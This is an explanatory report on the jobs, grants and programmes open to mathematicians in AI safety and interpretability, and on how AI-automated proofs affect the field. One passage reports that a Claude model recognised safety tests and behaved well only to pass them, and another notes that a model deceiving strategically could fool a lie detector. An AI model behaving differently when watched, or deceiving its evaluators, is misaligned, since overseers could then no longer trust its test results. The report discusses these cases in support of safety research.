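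MATS does not require a degree in mathematics. It has also had strong applicants from the theoretical side of physics, economics, philosophy and computer science, and says their background matters less than evidence that they can do hard formal work, ideally something they have written. A doctorate in mathematics is a good way to produce such writing, but a physicist with a careful paper has the same chance of being accepted.

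Only two of the track's eight streams are about what happens inside trained networks. ARC runs one and asks for a strong mathematical background. Its fellows work in ARC's offices, meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. The other suits people with strengths in mathematical modelling, machine learning engineering or both. Its applicants can offer a doctorate in any field as evidence of research experience.

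That second stream works on belief-state geometry, which studies how a network's activations represent its expectations about the process that produces its input. This work draws mathematicians and physicists, as does singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning. The research organisation Timaeus was working on singular learning theory when van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel announced the organisation in *Announcing Timaeus* (2023).

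The remaining streams cover subjects such as trust between humans and AI, AI welfare, and systems that can prove their own outputs correct. Mathematical ability alone isn't always enough. The mentor who works on trust describes an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. By that measure, someone who rates 5 out of 10 in both (25) is a better fit than someone who rates 9 in mathematics and 2 in philosophy (18).

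Universities have run shorter programmes, such as the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's six-week *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* in November and December 2025, which covered what neural networks do and how they learn. Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised it, and the institute noted that many mathematicians want to contribute. Participants could start learning the subject in that time, but the programme did not give them new jobs.

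Universities also employ many of the theorists in the earlier sections, though usually for other reasons. Goodman and Icard, for example, would probably be professors even if the field of interpretability didn't exist. Academics in such posts can work on the theory, but their jobs aren't evidence that a new graduate could get hired for doing so.

### Mathematical safety work that does not explain networks

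Some organisations hire theorists for AI safety but have no plans to work out what a trained network computes. One is the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs; the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it.

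RESI's founders want to repeat what happened in cryptography. Early encryption schemes were improvised, and people kept breaking and patching them. Researchers then wrote exact definitions of security and invented schemes that met them under stated mathematical assumptions. The founders hope to define safety properties in advance and design systems that provably have them. They say this complements interpretability. Their first topics may include verification, cryptographic mechanisms, incentives and legal mechanisms.

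RESI plans to recruit from mathematics, among other fields, and a mathematician could be useful there. But the posts would not be in the kind of work counted here, and the founders' experience suggests that many would suit theoretical computer scientists. RESI also promises to support the credit and careers of junior researchers, which is sensible for an institute that values sharing ideas over publishing them first.

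Shallow Review, an online catalogue of technical AI safety research, lists more theory of this kind, including ten papers on natural abstractions and six on the learning-theoretic agenda. Natural abstractions is the study of how different systems learn concepts and when one system's concepts can be translated into another's. The learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Natural abstractions is closer to interpretability, since a theory of how concepts form might predict what a researcher should find inside a network.

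### The large laboratories

Anthropic's STEM Fellows programme pays mathematicians well for four-month posts, but to test its model Claude rather than to explain networks. It accepts people with a doctorate and professional experience in mathematics, physics, engineering or several other sciences, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. Fellows look for long research problems on which Claude falls short, then build datasets, simulations and tests that show whether it can plan experiments and identify its own blind spots.

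The 2027 fellowships run from January 12 to May 8 and pay between $100,000 and $167,000, equivalent to $300,000 to $500,000 a year. More than 20 people took part in an earlier pilot, over twice as many as ARC employs. The participants didn't all come from mathematics, and the work relies more on their knowledge of a science than on their ability to build a theory of networks.

The laboratories also have interpretability teams. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, for instance, lists one in OpenAI's Safety Systems group. The count of nine excludes these teams because a list of teams doesn't show how many of their posts go to mathematicians and how many to engineers. This is the biggest gap in the count. If the laboratories employed ten mathematicians to work on these theories, the total would more than double.

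### Grants

Governments and foundations also pay for mathematical work on AI safety. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is supporting 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each, according to ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*. The total is at most £7.5 million, which would pay for 75 person-years of work at £100,000 a year per person.

Little of this money seems to go to interpretability. Ciaran McCreesh has a grant for verifying the programs that solve constraint problems, and Edoardo Manino has one for verifying AI safety at the hardware level. Jason Gross, the first author of the paper on compact proofs, has a grant for a project called SFBench. Francis Rhys Ward's project is the closest to interpretability. It is about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to output the information it represents internally.

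This funding area has emphasised verification from the start. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs, so that people could check an AI system's effects before relying on it. In August 2026, ARIA moved the area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. A larger programme, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, is building tools that let AI agents produce formally verified software. A logician who knows proof assistants might find work in that programme more easily than in any of the three strands.

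Two other funders name subjects closer to interpretability. The UK AI Security Institute funds research through the Alignment Project, whose agenda has a section on interpretability. The section includes the question of whether researchers can tell when an AI system is lying, and whether a method that works on today's models will work on future ones. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, writes in its agenda that we still know little about how training shapes a network's internal representations. A theorist could apply to either, but grants like these pay for projects, so the number of mathematicians they employ depends on who wins them.

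### Nine posts out of how many?

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse-engineering networks. Its examples include Geiger, Bushnaq and Heimersheim, so the estimate includes people who develop the theories of causal abstraction and superposition as well as people who run experiments.

These three are not among the nine, because Geiger's doctorate is in linguistics and no evidence was found that the other two were hired for mathematical training. ARC may not be part of the estimate, because Shallow Review seems to list its kind of work under another heading. The table therefore adds ARC's eight employees to both sides of the comparison, and does the same with MAISI's visitors.

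| Posts included | Full-time equivalent | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Icard's post at Goodfire | 1 | 0.5–1% |
| The same, plus everyone at ARC | 9 | 4–8% |
| The same, plus 30 MAISI visitors for four months, all working on interpretability | 19 | 9–16% |

Only the first two rows describe jobs that exist. The last row is a guess about 2027 and is probably too high, since some visitors will surely choose other subjects.

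These are shares of posts for people with mathematical skills, and mathematicians hold a smaller share. Icard's doctorate is in philosophy and Winer's background is in physics, so people who meet the strict definition of "mathematically trained" hold at most seven of the nine posts, or 3–6% of the total. If several of the other ARC employees are computer scientists, the figure could easily be half that.

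The estimate of 100 to 200 is rough, and reverse engineering is only one part of technical AI safety. According to Antena 3, dozens of other independent groups work on AI safety, many of them in the same Berkeley building as ARC. Some campaign for regulation and others test new models for dangerous abilities. The nine posts must therefore be a smaller share of everyone who works on technical safety than the table suggests.

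### When hiring time is the limit

Posts are few, but some mathematicians are interested. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic's account of conversations with colleagues, describes how quickly attitudes have changed. A year earlier, colleagues stared in disbelief when the author tried to explain the dangers of advanced AI. Now some ask what they should do, and the author has no good answer. Many are mainly afraid of losing their own work to AI, and senior researchers are leaving for the large laboratories.

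An organisation can have money and applicants and still be unable to hire quickly. In an online discussion, a mathematician leaving a postdoc in mathematical physics for AI safety said that Resolution, an AI safety organisation, had stopped taking applications for its learning theory team because too many people were applying. Its managers were spending their hiring time on less developed teams. The mathematician concluded that hiring is sometimes limited by the time available to assess applicants rather than by their interest.

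This is one person's account of one team, and it concerns learning theory rather than interpretability, but small groups are likely to have the same problem. If 100 people apply to an organisation of eight and each application takes an hour to read, reading them all would take one researcher two and a half weeks before the first interview. Judging whether an applicant can find the right definition for a new problem takes much longer than an hour, and only the people who do the research can judge it.

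MATS does part of this task. Applicants go through a central review, and only those who pass go on to interviews and further tests for particular streams. ARC can then watch a fellow work for ten weeks before deciding whether to offer them a job. MAISI's plan to teach a group of professors together could save time in a similar way, but someone will still have to choose which of them to keep.

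## Would hiring more mathematicians help?

In November 2026, Tsimerman, who is starting the new institute for mathematicians, made the case to the general public for hiring them. *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) calls mathematics critical to understanding the theoretical foundation of a technology in a precise and rigorous way. Few people would disagree with that as a general principle, but justifying new posts also depends on several more specific claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

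### The argument for hiring them

Hiring more mathematicians would help only if trained neural networks have structure that mathematics can describe. It isn't enough that a network is a mathematical object, because a payroll program is one too, and understanding it doesn't take an algebraist. In Harvard's *A beautiful puzzle*, Thomas Fel, a vision-model researcher who was about to join Goodfire, compares a network to a glass box, because we can see every number inside it but don't know what the numbers mean. Some networks do have structure that mathematics can describe, such as the network that adds by combining angles. Nobody knows how much of a large language model is like that.

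There is strong evidence that the field's main terms lack definitions. Researchers have not agreed on what a feature is or what makes an interpretation valid, and ARC has no formal definition of the mechanistic estimates it is looking for. But some of these gaps are not mathematical. The dispute about whether a network's neurons have a special status is partly about what an explanation is for, and mathematicians have no special authority on that question.

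Mathematicians have a lot of practice making definitions. Resolution, the organisation that had too many applicants for its learning theory team, suggests in its founding statement that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. But people from other fields can do it too. The definition of a modular feature comes from the causal abstraction paper, whose corresponding authors hold doctorates in linguistics and philosophy.

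Better definitions are worth paying for only if they make AI systems safer or easier to understand. Resolution argues that the laboratories' methods may work in every situation researchers test without showing when they will fail elsewhere, whereas a theory could give a reason to expect good behaviour in new situations. In *How and why mathematics will both underpin and lead the next generation*, Grindrod (2026) claims more broadly that mathematics can supply provable results and bounds on performance.

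So far, proofs have provided such bounds only for very small trained networks. Resolution hopes for guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about training, and for experiments that bring real training closer to those assumptions. It does not aim to prove guarantees about neural networks themselves. It also acknowledges that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. The case for hiring more mathematicians therefore depends on a prediction that more theory would make advanced AI safer.

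### A team that gave up on complete explanations

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the best known in the field, changed direction at the end of 2025. The team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had been disappointed by progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for safety, chooses a measurable proxy task to stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

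The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It had judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a network's activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what the remaining error meant or how small it had to be. The team learned more by using the autoencoders on tasks. For example, it predicted that a classifier built on their features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which seems to have been mostly false.

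A mathematician could reply that we need theory to work out how small the error must be. That may be right, but the team didn't need an answer to lower the priority of this research.

Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behaviour in the usual safety tests fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. The researchers made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations. This made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method, and the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

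Google DeepMind's team does not consider toy models, or tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, good default settings for research. It worries that people will study quirks that don't appear in advanced models, so it expects stronger justification for such projects. This is a problem for much of the theory of superposition, because its experiments mostly use toy models.

The evidence behind the team's change of direction concerns only sparse autoencoders and complete reverse-engineering. The team did not test causal abstraction or the limits on computing in superposition. It calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and says it would welcome a complicated method from theory that verifiably works. Simple methods can succeed without anyone knowing when they will fail. According to the work on curved features, one reason steering might fail is that a straight line between two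 activations can leave the curve the model uses.

The team points out that a lie detector could score well on a proxy task by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and then miss a model that deceives strategically. Alignment maps have a similar problem, since a high score can come from something other than what researchers want to measure.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from fundamental science. The commenter's example was Newton, who could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had the theory. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Neither offered data. We remember Newton because his theory succeeded, so a fair comparison would also have to count the theories that led nowhere.

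The team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising, but proving theorems has usually taken much longer.

### What cheap proofs change

Theorems are becoming much faster to prove and check. Formalising a proof means translating it into a programming language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes how AI systems went in six months from being able to formalise research mathematics to doing it easily.

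In October 2026, Resolution used such systems to formalise Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem it needs for singular learning theory. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and the right answer is always 0. The network is perfect whenever a or b is 0, so the best weights form two lines that cross. The crossing point is an example of a singularity. The theorem states roughly that one can replace a shape that has singularities with a smooth one.

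Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* how Resolution produced its Lean code. A researcher worked with AI agents on a short plan that people could follow and a 112-page plan divided into tiny steps, which stayed close to the existing literature. One agent then directed others, which worked out the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked progress. Resolution estimates that the tokens cost $135,000, or about 23 cents per line of Lean.

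| Result | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution of singularities (Resolution) | About a week | 600,000 |
| Partial regularity of solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations (Armstrong and collaborators) | About 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two further regularity theorems for the same equations (Armstrong and collaborators) | About 48 hours | 208,000 |
| A 145-page paper on anomalous diffusion (Armstrong and collaborators) | About 36 hours | 270,000 |

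The $135,000 is about half the $250,000 a year used earlier to estimate the cost of a visiting mathematician. It paid for a checked version of a known theorem rather than a new theorem. Resolution says the code has already helped it extend parts of singular learning theory, but this is Resolution's own assessment.

AI systems can also find new proofs cheaply. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had tried 100 problems and solved ten, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, still much less than a year of a mathematician's time.

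When proofs are easy to get, people whose main skill is proving other people's statements are therefore less valuable. But Lean can't check whether a statement is worth proving. Suppose we ask an AI system to prove that some reversible alignment map makes the wrong explanation of the XOR network pass every swap. The statement is true, so the system might well prove it, and Lean would accept the proof. But we would learn nothing about the network, because the map can contain the answers.

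A useful theorem requires someone to notice this and restrict the map. Allowing only linear maps isn't enough, as the adding network with an idle neuron showed. Choosing the right restriction takes someone who understands both the proof and the purpose of the explanation. As proofs become easier to produce, such a person can try many more definitions in a week, so their time should become more valuable.

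Automated checking would also prevent some mistakes, such as the one in the first calculations for packing circuits into one network, if the formal statement covered several layers.

The translation into Lean can go wrong too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) say in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system can change the meaning of an argument to produce a version that Lean accepts. They say this happened with OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and that the Lean version does not match the written one. They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is about handling all possible texts, so a person can still check whether a particular definition means what its author intended.

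Lean experts want people to keep control of such choices. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems but warn that formalising everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage.

Mathematicians now have a problem that resembles interpretability. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. The nonprofit that develops Lean has "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but it is far too long for any person to check. As with a network's weights, people can inspect any part of it but can't take in the whole. People who learn to extract ideas from such proofs may also be good at explaining networks, though nobody has tested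 this.

### How long people will choose the theorems

The argument that mathematicians will become more valuable assumes that AI systems will remain worse than people at choosing definitions and questions. Two new Fields medallists disagreed about this at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Yu Deng, who expects mathematicians to develop new theories while AI fills in the technical details. Tsimerman told the same reporter that people had earlier said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never do research mathematics. He expects AI to be better than professional mathematicians at their current work "very shortly".

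Both are predictions. Resolution says in its founding statement that AI systems do not yet have the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove, but could acquire it. An AI system has already written the first version of Levine's open problems, but there is no measure of how many of those questions are worth answering.

If Tsimerman's prediction is right, the mathematicians he wants to recruit might still do important work on AI safety in the next few years, but a funder could not promise them that the work will last a whole career. That favours semester-long visits like those his institute is planning.

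### Who would come

Many early-career mathematicians say they have become less likely to stay in academia. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8, 2026. They asked whether the probability of continuing in academic mathematics had risen or fallen over the last couple of months, and 69.9% of the 266 people who answered said it had fallen.

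The question does not measure how many people will leave, because someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% counts the same as someone who has already applied elsewhere. Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check. They distributed it through email lists and word of mouth, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Nearly everyone answered before OpenAI released more than 700 further results on October 6.

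Mathematicians at the July congress were calmer. Many of the more than 20 who spoke to Understanding AI were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work in the near future. They are hard to compare with the survey respondents because the congress interviews included established professors and the survey did not. AI also made further advances in mathematics in August and September.

Mathematicians who leave universities won't necessarily go into interpretability. In the survey's published comments on careers, one person was considering AI safety, provided they became worried enough about existential risk and believed they could make a difference. Another expected AI to force them out of mathematics eventually but planned to continue for now. A third wondered whether to study something more applied. These comments come from a random half of the responses and are too few to estimate how many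 mathematicians would move into safety work.

Employers also want different people from those most likely to leave. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by 2028, but it does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. About 85% of survey respondents were graduate students. Resolution believes a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found teams is already one of the limits on how fast funders can spend money.

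Universities could help by letting established mathematicians work in the field without resigning. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends flexible leave, joint appointments and partnerships that advance AI safety. It also recommends that hiring committees give credit for new questions and conjectures as well as theorems. If departments follow this advice, a professor could spend two years on the definition of a feature and have work that their own department would recognize. Such professors could also mentor the graduate students whom Resolution does not plan to take.
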